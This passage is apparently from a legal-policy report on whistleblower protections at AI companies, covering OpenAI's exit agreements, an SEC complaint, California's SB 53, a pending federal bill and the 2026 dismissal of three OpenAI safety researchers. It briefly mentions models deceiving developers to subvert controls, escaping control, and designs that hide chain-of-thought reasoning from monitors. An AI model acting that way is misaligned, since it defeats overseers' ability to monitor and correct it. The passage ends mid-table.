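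Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, added to the confusion. It titled its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), but insisted in the text that the complaint's details must remain confidential.

The complaint may go further than the letter. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, explained that the complaint requested an investigation of both the agreements and any "underlying issues or misconduct" that employees may have been too intimidated to disclose. The four violations listed in the letter all concern contract terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the whistleblowers gave the SEC only the contracts or also evidence of fraud or a safety failure.

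On 1 August Grassley wrote to Altman himself. Grassley (2024) cited the Post's reporting that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May, and asked three questions:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
- How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had the company allowed each disclosure?
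- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis, and with what outcome?

The second question was a good test of whether employees needed the company's consent. Records of requests for consent would have shown that employees believed they needed it. An answer of "none" would have been harder to interpret, because employees might have had no need to ask or might have been afraid to. The answer to the third question would have shown whether the SEC had opened an investigation. If OpenAI answered in writing, neither the company nor Grassley appears to have published the answers.

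### The four allegations

Kohn stated each allegation in a line or two and supported it with footnotes to earlier SEC orders. Those orders are public, but the OpenAI documents meant to prove the facts are among the complaint's confidential exhibits. Outsiders can check an allegation only where someone has separately made the company's wording public.

Kohn's first allegation was that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. He cited a 2022 order against Brink's, the cash-transport company. The leaked exit agreement gives the allegation some support, because it banned disparaging statements to any third party, which would include a report of fraud to a federal agency. But the exception could have been in a part of the agreement outside the published excerpt.

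He also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This charge most resembles the KBR case, which he cited along with orders against Brink's, BlueLinx and Guggenheim Securities. If true, it is also the most serious of the four. Ruth, the invented model tester, could not ask her employer for permission to report without revealing her plan and losing the anonymity that the SEC offers. The known excerpts from OpenAI's exit papers contain no such requirement, but it may have been in the agreements that employees signed on joining, which Kohn's letter also covered.

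Public evidence is strongest for the allegation about secrecy. Kohn objected that OpenAI required signers to keep confidential agreements that, he said, broke securities law. He cited as precedent a January 2024 order against J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million for making clients promise not to disclose "the existence or terms" of their settlements with it. OpenAI's exit agreement similarly bound signers to keep its terms confidential "now and forever". An employee who obeyed that literally could not show the SEC the document, and the agency would have had trouble learning of the other clauses.

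The remaining allegation was that OpenAI made employees waive the awards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. Kohn cited five orders on this subject, from BlueLinx in 2016 to the streaming company Gaia in 2023. He did not quote OpenAI's waiver, so it is unclear whether it mentioned such awards by name or whether he was relying on a broad release of claims. Either way, the effect on an employee could be large, because reporting an employer can end a career and an award is the only compensation for that risk. If Ruth had waived it, she could still report, but with no prospect of an award.

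Kohn also told The Washington Post that OpenAI's agreements had threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to federal authorities. None of the four allegations mentions such a threat. The agreements might have contained one, or they might have warned in general terms that disclosing trade secrets can be a crime, without making an exception for reports to the government. Readers can't tell which without seeing the wording.

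Kohn's firm brought the complaint that led to the first successful SEC action over restrictive agreements, in 2015. The firm also had a financial interest in the subject. Luskin (2024), who worked for the firm, wrote in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* that the firm wanted the SEC to pay awards to people who report illegal agreements. This is a reason to read Kohn's summaries of the contracts with some care, but he had given the SEC the documents, so its staff could check the summaries against them.

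### What the whistleblowers wanted, and what OpenAI answered

Kohn asked the SEC's commissioners to approve an investigation immediately. He wanted the agency to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement with a nondisclosure clause. He also wanted the company to be required to tell all past and current employees about its violations and their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously. He requested a fine for "each improper agreement" and an order to cure the chilling effect of the company's past practices.

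The notices demanded would have filled a gap left by OpenAI's memo of May 2024. As the press described the memo, a former employee could have read it and concluded that she was now free to complain in public, without learning that she had always been allowed to contact the SEC.

OpenAI did not publicly answer the allegations one by one. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. After Grassley's letter, another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the policy protected reports to any national, federal, state or local government agency, according to the Press Herald. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

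Neither spokesperson addressed what the older agreements contained, or denied that employees had needed consent to speak to federal authorities or had waived their whistleblower awards. A whistleblower policy helps staff who have read it and believe that it overrides their contracts. Someone who left in 2022 would more likely have consulted the agreement she signed than the policy.

Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs* quotes Kohn as writing that enforcement was critical "even if OpenAI is making reforms", because other technology companies needed to see that there was a penalty. He also pointed out that the SEC had sanctioned KBR even though the company agreed to correct its wording and contact employees who had signed the old version.

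### How strong was the case?

Earlier settlements suggest that the SEC could have brought a case if OpenAI's contracts contained what Kohn alleged. Apart from KBR and Monolith, the most useful comparison is D. E. Shaw, a New York investment adviser that the SEC (2023) charged three weeks after Monolith.

| Company and year | Wording penalised | Fine | Had it silenced anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Witnesses could be dismissed for discussing an internal investigation with outsiders without approval from the company's lawyers | $130,000 | The SEC found no apparent instance |
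| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | Staff could not disclose confidential information without authorisation unless the law required it; leavers had to affirm that they had filed no complaint with any agency | $10 million | The SEC's announcement identified no one |
| Monolith, 2023 | Leavers gave up any right to money awarded by an agency | $225,000 | The SEC knew of no attempt to enforce the clause |

Monolith's agreements were the mildest of the three. They let former employees take part in government investigations but not recover "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" that an agency awarded, as National Law Review reported. The investigation covered only 22 agreements, according to the law firm Willkie. Dubow, Reid and Adler (2023), in *SEC Charges Privately Held Monolith Resources for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rules*, noted that the SEC was unaware of any attempt to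 enforce the waiver. Monolith, a private company, still had to pay. If OpenAI's agreements contained a similar waiver, Kohn's fourth allegation alone would have been enough for a case.

D. E. Shaw's conduct most resembles OpenAI's equity threat. About 400 departing employees had to sign its release to receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. OpenAI told departing employees to sign or lose their vested units. But D. E. Shaw also made people state that they had not complained to any government body, and nothing public shows that OpenAI did the same.

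The D. E. Shaw case also weakens OpenAI's defence that it had a whistleblower policy. In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that they could contact regulators without telling the firm. The SEC charged it anyway, because its releases still had the old wording. Littler noted that the firm changed the releases only in June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating, and that the agency treated their "plain language" as an obstacle to reporting. OpenAI could fairly reply that it rewrote its documents within months of the first press reports, whereas D. E. Shaw took about six years after its email. That might have persuaded the SEC to seek a smaller fine or take no action, but it would not undo any violation in agreements that people had already signed.

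A fine would probably have been small by OpenAI's standards. Before the D. E. Shaw case, the SEC had never fined anyone more than $400,000 for breaches of this rule alone, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*. Brink's paid that amount over unlawful clauses in the contracts of at least 10,000 employees, or about $40 per employee. Monolith paid roughly $10,000 per agreement and D. E. Shaw $25,000 per release, though D. E. Shaw's fine also covered employment agreements.

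The LessWrong list roughly estimates that 500 former OpenAI employees *might* have signed. If that many had signed unlawful agreements, the fine would be $20,000 at the Brink's rate, about $5 million at Monolith's, and $12.5 million at D. E. Shaw's. The SEC does not set fines by multiplying in this way, but the range indicates the scale. Even the highest figure is less than the value of the vested units held by 14 employees in Ruth's position. For a company then valued at $86 billion, the bad publicity and the compulsory letters to former staff would have mattered more than the fine.

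### What happened next

The SEC does not appear to have published an order against OpenAI over its agreements, or announced that it opened or closed an investigation. Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether an investigation had begun, and the agency did not reply to its questions. The response might have been only an acknowledgement, or it might have been a request for an interview. No further details seem to have emerged by late 2026.

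In May 2026, several Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's possible conflicts of interest before OpenAI listed its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. The agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that it was monitoring what AI companies disclose to investors, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). Neither development concerned exit agreements, so they don't show what became of Kohn's complaint.

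The SEC very likely has not penalised OpenAI over the agreements. It announced its settlements with KBR, D. E. Shaw and Monolith, and it would have had strong reason to announce one with such a well-known company, because these cases are meant to warn other employers.

The available evidence doesn't show whether the SEC investigated. The agency usually conducts investigations in private and need not announce that it has dropped one. Its yearly lists of cases, such as the SEC's *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), record the actions it filed, so an inquiry that ended without charges would not appear there. The whistleblowers are anonymous and their lawyer promised to keep the complaint confidential, so they are unlikely to report its progress. The public record would look the same if SEC staff had never opened a file, had read the contracts and found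 the necessary exceptions in them, had accepted OpenAI's revisions as sufficient, or were still working on the case.

A change of leadership is another possible explanation. Gensler, to whom Kohn had written, no longer chairs the SEC. Under his successor, Paul Atkins, the agency has criticised some of the previous commission's cases, including those that imposed $2.3 billion in penalties on firms for failing to preserve staff messages. It called them "an inappropriate use of enforcement resources" that did little for investors. Those cases were about record-keeping, and the agency did not mention Rule 21F-17 in its criticism. But commissioners who hold that view might also hesitate to fine a company for contract wording that it had already changed and that had not been shown to silence anybody.

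The lack of an announced penalty is poor evidence that OpenAI's agreements were lawful. The company's planned stock-market listing may provide more information, because a prospectus normally describes government investigations that could matter to investors. But it might not mention a closed inquiry that cost the company nothing.

### Reports outside the rule

Even a complete victory for the whistleblowers would have protected only some of what AI employees might want to disclose, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. Suppose an employee knows that her company cut a four-week safety test to one week. If the company told investors that it had completed the full test, she could report a possible fraud to the SEC, and the company could not use her confidentiality agreement to stop her. She would not need to prove the fraud first, since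 the rule covers "possible" violations.

Such a report is plausible. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false or misleading statements about their use of AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove. A developer that misled investors about its safety testing could face a similar charge if the testing was important enough to the investors' decisions.

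But if Ruth's company never told investors about the test, shortening it may break no securities law, however dangerous the model, and Rule 21F-17 would then give her little help. The rule also doesn't protect her if she takes her evidence to a newspaper or to independent researchers, even if it shows fraud. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The rule would not have covered that, because the recipient was not the SEC.

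## Which disclosures are protected, and which confidentiality duties remain?

American law gives no one a general right to reveal a company's secrets in the public interest. It protects many reports to government agencies and some reports inside a company, but very few to anyone else. If a company releases a former employee from her nondisparagement clause, she can criticize the company to anyone, but her confidentiality agreement still limits the evidence she can give them.

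Suppose Ruth's former employer has released her from every promise not to criticise it. She knows that managers cut a four-week safety test to one week, and she remembers the confidential results.

| Whom Ruth tells | "Leadership cut corners on testing" | The confidential results | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government agency | Allowed | Largely protected, if she suspects a breach of the law | Federal trade-secret immunity, and Rule 21F-17 for reports to the SEC |
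| A manager or director of the company | Allowed | Normally no breach, because the information already belongs to the company | Her confidentiality agreement |
| An outside safety organisation | Allowed | Breach, unless the company has authorised it | Her confidentiality agreement |
| The press or public | Allowed | Breach, with narrow exceptions for unlawful conduct | Her confidentiality agreement, limited by state law |

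### A government agency

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people's jobs. Ruth no longer has hers, so she mainly needs protection against a lawsuit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides some under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. Individuals are not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity also covers former employees, so Ruth could take the results to a lawyer before deciding whether to report anything.

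Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees. An employer that omits it from an employee's agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act when it sues that employee over a trade secret.

The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so the company could still sue Ruth for breaching her confidentiality agreement. Courts often refuse to enforce such agreements against people who report lawbreaking to the authorities, but her protection would depend on a judge's view of public policy. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no right to open.

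The larger problem is that a disclosure must concern a suspected violation to be protected. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the AI employees who published the June 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also write that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, and that the law offered him little protection.

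That argument has been weaker in California since SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If Ruth's company had promised a four-week test in its framework, cutting the test to one week could violate state law. She could then report it to the state's Attorney General and claim the federal immunity. If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, she would find it much harder to identify a violation.

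California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, has the same limit, because it protects an employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a breach of federal, state or local law. She can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The section also bars a later employer from punishing her for reporting an earlier one, which could matter to Ruth if she has found a new job. But it exempts employers' rules and actions that protect trade secrets, and a company might invoke that exemption if the test results revealed how its model worked.

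### What SB 53 adds, and for whom

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. A developer of the most advanced models may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or punish her for doing so. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, and she must have reasonable cause for her belief. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to address the problem.

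The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged one user's delusions would not meet this definition, even if its developer had tested it poorly.

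A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The incidents listed in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. As a model tester, Ruth would probably have qualified while she worked at the company, but an engineer on another team who heard about the shortened test over lunch probably would not have.

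*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final definition does not mention former employees. Ruth could argue that a contract the law forbade when she worked for the company can't bind her after she leaves. But if she signed or left before 2026, even that argument becomes difficult.

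Someone in her position therefore gets more help from SB 53's duties on developers than from its whistleblower provisions. A breach of those duties is a violation of state law that she can report, and the federal immunity doesn't depend on her having a job.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The Act has covered Anthropic since the company's shares were listed in November 2026, but it does not protect an employee who reports only that a model is dangerous.

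### The pending federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would apply nationwide and, unlike SB 53, would expressly protect former employees and independent contractors. It would protect people who report an "AI violation" or a security vulnerability to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress (U.S. Congress, 2025).

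Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that a violation would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. Ruth could therefore report the shortened test even if it broke no other law. She would not have to prove that the company broke the law, as long as she acted in good faith (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*).

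The bill bars discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment". This might help a former employee who was excluded from a share sale because she had reported the company to Congress. It would not help her if she was excluded for giving an interview, because the bill does not protect disclosures to journalists.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, wants Congress to add to the bill a provision modelled on Rule 21F-17 that would ban impeding reports, including through confidentiality or nondisparagement agreements. Without it, the bill would compensate people for retaliation but do less about clauses that discourage them from reporting.

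Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. That need not hurt a bill with sponsors in both parties, but Grassley will no longer chair the committee from which he has promoted it.

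### European reports

The European Union already has broader protection. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work, and still covers them after the job has ended. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. Under the Act's timetable, the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

A person who reports through the directive's channels is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported. The same rule applies to trade secrets, and no agreement can waive these rights. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess serious risks, so a badly shortened evaluation could be a reportable breach.

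This may not help Ruth much. She worked in the United States under an American contract, and a Californian court might not accept European law as a defence. The directive also takes effect through each member state's own legislation, and Britain, where many Google DeepMind researchers work, no longer has to implement it.

### A manager or the board

Ruth can usually tell a director of her former company what she knows without revealing a secret to an outsider, but a current employee who does the same has to worry about losing her job.

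SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the California Legislature's summary, employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities present a catastrophic danger or that the developer has violated the law. The developer must also send the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation.

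OpenAI adopted broader internal rules before the law existed. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2024), dated October 2024, covers officers, employees and "extended workers". They can take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or a 24-hour anonymous line. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if it proves unfounded, and forbids staff from trying to identify people who use the line anonymously. The policy also allows reports to any government agency that enforces laws or regulations.

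The policy is less helpful for concerns about lawful decisions. It defines AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies, and OpenAI may escalate certain categories of misconduct to the board's audit committee. Concerns about strategy, research plans or product launches go to "the appropriate teams" responsible for those subjects. An employee who thinks a launch is legal but reckless may therefore have her complaint referred to the people who planned the launch. OpenAI also asks staff not to investigate on their own, so she may have trouble gathering enough evidence to persuade anyone else.

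OpenAI's 2024 policy does not mention trade secrets, the press or outside safety groups. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version in January 2026 and said that confidentiality agreements still prohibited current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. It defended the ban partly by citing its technology's importance for national security. It also listed the California Attorney General's Office among the agencies staff could report to.

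Anthropic handles internal safety reports partly through the reporting system in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers violations of that policy. As at OpenAI, an employee's position is strongest when she can point to a rule the company has broken.

A ban on retaliation protects employees only to the extent that they can prove why they were dismissed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The reason for Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 was also disputed. OpenAI accused him of a leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers and that the company's real objection was that he had taken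 security concerns to the board.

California law makes cases like these somewhat easier to prove. Under both section 1102.5 and SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### An outside safety organisation

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. The case concerned employees sharing information with outside safety researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

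The dispute concerned the chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Researchers read these notes to catch misbehaviour, and Balesni and Korbak feared that new model designs would leave them less to read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal asking companies not to pursue such designs. Balesni said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

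Greenblatt was also working on the Hugging Face inquiry, as a contractor for METR. Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company fired all three.

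OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, as KJZZ reported, that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

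The researchers denied giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also denied being The Information's source and said senior executives and board members had known about their outside contacts. Greenblatt also denied leaking anything to The Information.

The three fired researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details or written explanation. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she still had access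 from an earlier recruiting task, opened the message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not say what the problem was.

#### Does any law protect this kind of disclosure?

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said that existing law protects California whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private third parties such as safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm view on OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers, because he did not know what they had shared or with whom.

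The lists of recipients in section 1102.5 and SB 53 support his reading. The federal bill would not have protected disclosures to a safety organisation either. If OpenAI can show that it fired the researchers for giving confidential information to Greenblatt, these whistleblower laws are unlikely to protect them.

But Korbak also makes a claim that Bullock's argument does not cover. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning colleagues for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. If those internal warnings concerned a breach of the law, or a catastrophic danger as SB 53 defines it, the law may have protected them, and his messages to Greenblatt would matter mainly as OpenAI's defence. He would still have to show that his warnings met the statutory test, and a general fear about future model designs might not be specific enough.

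Later reporting also complicates the description of Greenblatt as an outside third party. OpenAI had let METR investigate, METR had engaged Greenblatt, and Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt. An employee doesn't need a whistleblower law to discuss a subject with someone if her company has authorised it, but she does need to know what the permission covers, and the company may disagree with her about that.

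#### What nobody outside can judge yet

Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages. If Balesni sent only a proposal with the secrets removed, as he says, he may have breached nothing. If one of the researchers described an unreleased model's design, OpenAI had an ordinary ground for dismissal, whatever the person's motives. Sending the messages might also have broken a rule about approved apps, even if they contained nothing secret. Firing someone for that would look harsh unless the company treated other staff the same way.

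The disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak but don't prove there was one. Korbak called the setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and it may have deleted evidence that would have cleared the researchers as well as evidence against them.

OpenAI's reluctance to publish details is also ambiguous. An employer may have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, and it can't easily prove that someone revealed a secret design without describing it. But silence would suit OpenAI equally well if its evidence were weak. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thought OpenAI's statements were consistent with anything from a pretext to an offence that left it no choice but to fire.

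Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three people it had fired had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answer could help show whether this was an isolated breach or a pattern. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they wanted answers by 13 November.

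The dismissals may discourage staff from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is reasonable if employees don't know which messages led to the dismissals. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with external safety organisations.

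Anthropic has tried a rule of this kind. In October 2026 it announced that METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An Anthropic researcher could therefore discuss a failed test with METR without fearing for her job, but she could not share the type of information OpenAI suspected had leaked. Anthropic granted this permission and could withdraw it. The permission also doesn't cover Ruth, who no longer works there and would need her own permission to discuss confidential results with METR.

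### The press and the public

A former employee who gives confidential test results to a newspaper has the least protection. She can repeat anything already public and give her opinion, but otherwise her confidentiality agreement applies in full.

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code bars employers from using a nondisparagement or separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". These include harassment, discrimination and other conduct the person reasonably believes is unlawful. The section protects disclosures to the public as well as to officials, and has applied to such separation agreements since 2022.

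Ruth could argue that a company now acts unlawfully when it breaks its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires companies to comply with theirs. A company might answer that the section concerns the treatment of workers and lets employers protect trade secrets. Ruth's argument is plausible enough to raise with a lawyer, but relying on it to publish the results would be risky.

Federal labour law gives a narrower protection, which lets most employees who are not supervisors discuss their working conditions together and take complaints about them to the press. Two testers could probably complain publicly that impossible deadlines were exhausting their team, but they would have a weaker claim to protection if they complained only that the model was dangerous to the public. For now, the *McLaren Macomb* ruling applies this right to severance agreements.

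The EU's directive comes closest to protecting a disclosure to the press about a safety failure. A person can go public if she reported a breach to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can also go public immediately if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or the authorities are unlikely to deal with it. AIWI wants the American bill to include a similar protection for when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

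Such a rule would have drawbacks. A journalist or researcher can't be relied on to protect a model's design as a government agency would, and a company that thinks its staff will share secrets with outsiders may give fewer employees access to those secrets. But an agency may lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous result, or the will to act on it. The European rule addresses both concerns by requiring most people to report to the authorities first.

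#### Criticism that nobody can check

Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he was allowed to say so. A departing employee who signed OpenAI's exit agreement before May 2024 could not safely have written that, but by 2026 a current employee could. The company later said it had valued the three researchers' willingness to speak up.

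He was free to give his opinion of the company, but the dispute over his dismissal was about information. Ruth faces the same limit. If the company denies that managers cut corners, she can't respond with the dates and results of the test without risking a breach of her confidentiality agreement, and the risk grows as her evidence gets more specific.

An agency can resolve a dispute like this because it can demand the company's records. Nolan reported that California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. If Ruth told his office which test to ask about, it could check her account without her publishing anything. The public might still learn very little, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report each year from 2027 on what covered employees have told his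 office, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

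## Did insiders say more once the clauses were lifted?

More former OpenAI employees criticised the company publicly after it gave up the clauses in May 2024 than before. But most of them offered judgments that outsiders could not check, and some of the best-known critics had never promised to keep quiet.

### Who spoke, and what they offered

The table lists prominent cases. A "checkable fact" is a claim about a particular event or document that records could confirm or refute. The first two people listed spoke before OpenAI's memo of 23 May.

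| Date | Who | Signed the ban on criticism? | Released by OpenAI? | What they offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | No, he refused | Not needed | A general judgment that OpenAI would not behave responsibly |
| 17 May 2024 | Jan Leike | Unclear | Not yet, if he had signed | Mostly judgment, that safety had come second to products |
| From late May 2024 | Jacob Hilton | Yes | Yes | Checkable facts about his own agreement and release |
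| 4 June 2024 | Seven former employees, in an open letter | Hilton had, Kokotajlo had not, the rest unclear | Hilton yes, the rest unclear | General judgments about AI companies |
| 4 June 2024 | Kokotajlo, in the New York Times | No | Not needed | One checkable claim, about a Microsoft release, which Microsoft denied |
| 17 September 2024 | William Saunders, to the US Senate | Unclear | Unclear | A general reason for resigning, and a claim about weak security |
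| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former employees, in a court brief | Hilton had, Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger had not, the rest unclear | Hilton yes, the rest unclear | Judgments and some factual claims |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI earlier that year | No report that he had | Not applicable, if he had not signed | General judgments |

Saunders (2024) told the senators he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI", a reason no document could prove or disprove. He also testified that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have stolen its most advanced models, a claim the company's security records could confirm or refute.

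Five former OpenAI employees signed the open letter by name, and four of them (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) also joined the brief that Goldman reported. In total, thirteen former employees put their names to at least one of the two documents, under 3% of the more than 500 who, by the LessWrong estimate, might have signed exit agreements. Goldman (2025) also reported that later in April 2025, nine former employees joined more than 20 other experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring.

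Hilton is the clearest case of a critic whom OpenAI had bound to a nondisparagement clause and then released. Kokotajlo and Krueger had never agreed to one, and it is unclear whether most of the others had. So the longer list of critics after May 2024 does not show that they spoke because OpenAI lifted the clauses.

The effect is easier to see in what people said about the agreements themselves. Hilton, Beth Barnes and the employee who left in 2017 described what they had signed and what OpenAI later wrote to them, checkable facts that a cautious signer could not have shared earlier. Information about safety practices did not increase in the same way.

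### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared twelve days after OpenAI's memo. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the group behind it formed after Kokotajlo wrote publicly about leaving OpenAI and declining to sign. Its members asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- The company would not make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
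- It would help set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would let them raise concerns about risk with the public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The first request went further than OpenAI's memo. It made no exception for mutual agreements, and it arguably protected a person's place in a share sale as a "vested economic benefit". But it covered only criticism related to risk, whereas the ban OpenAI had given up applied to criticism of any kind.

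Only the last request might have let Ruth, the former model tester, publish her test results. The signers limited it by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one.

Thirteen people signed.

| | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
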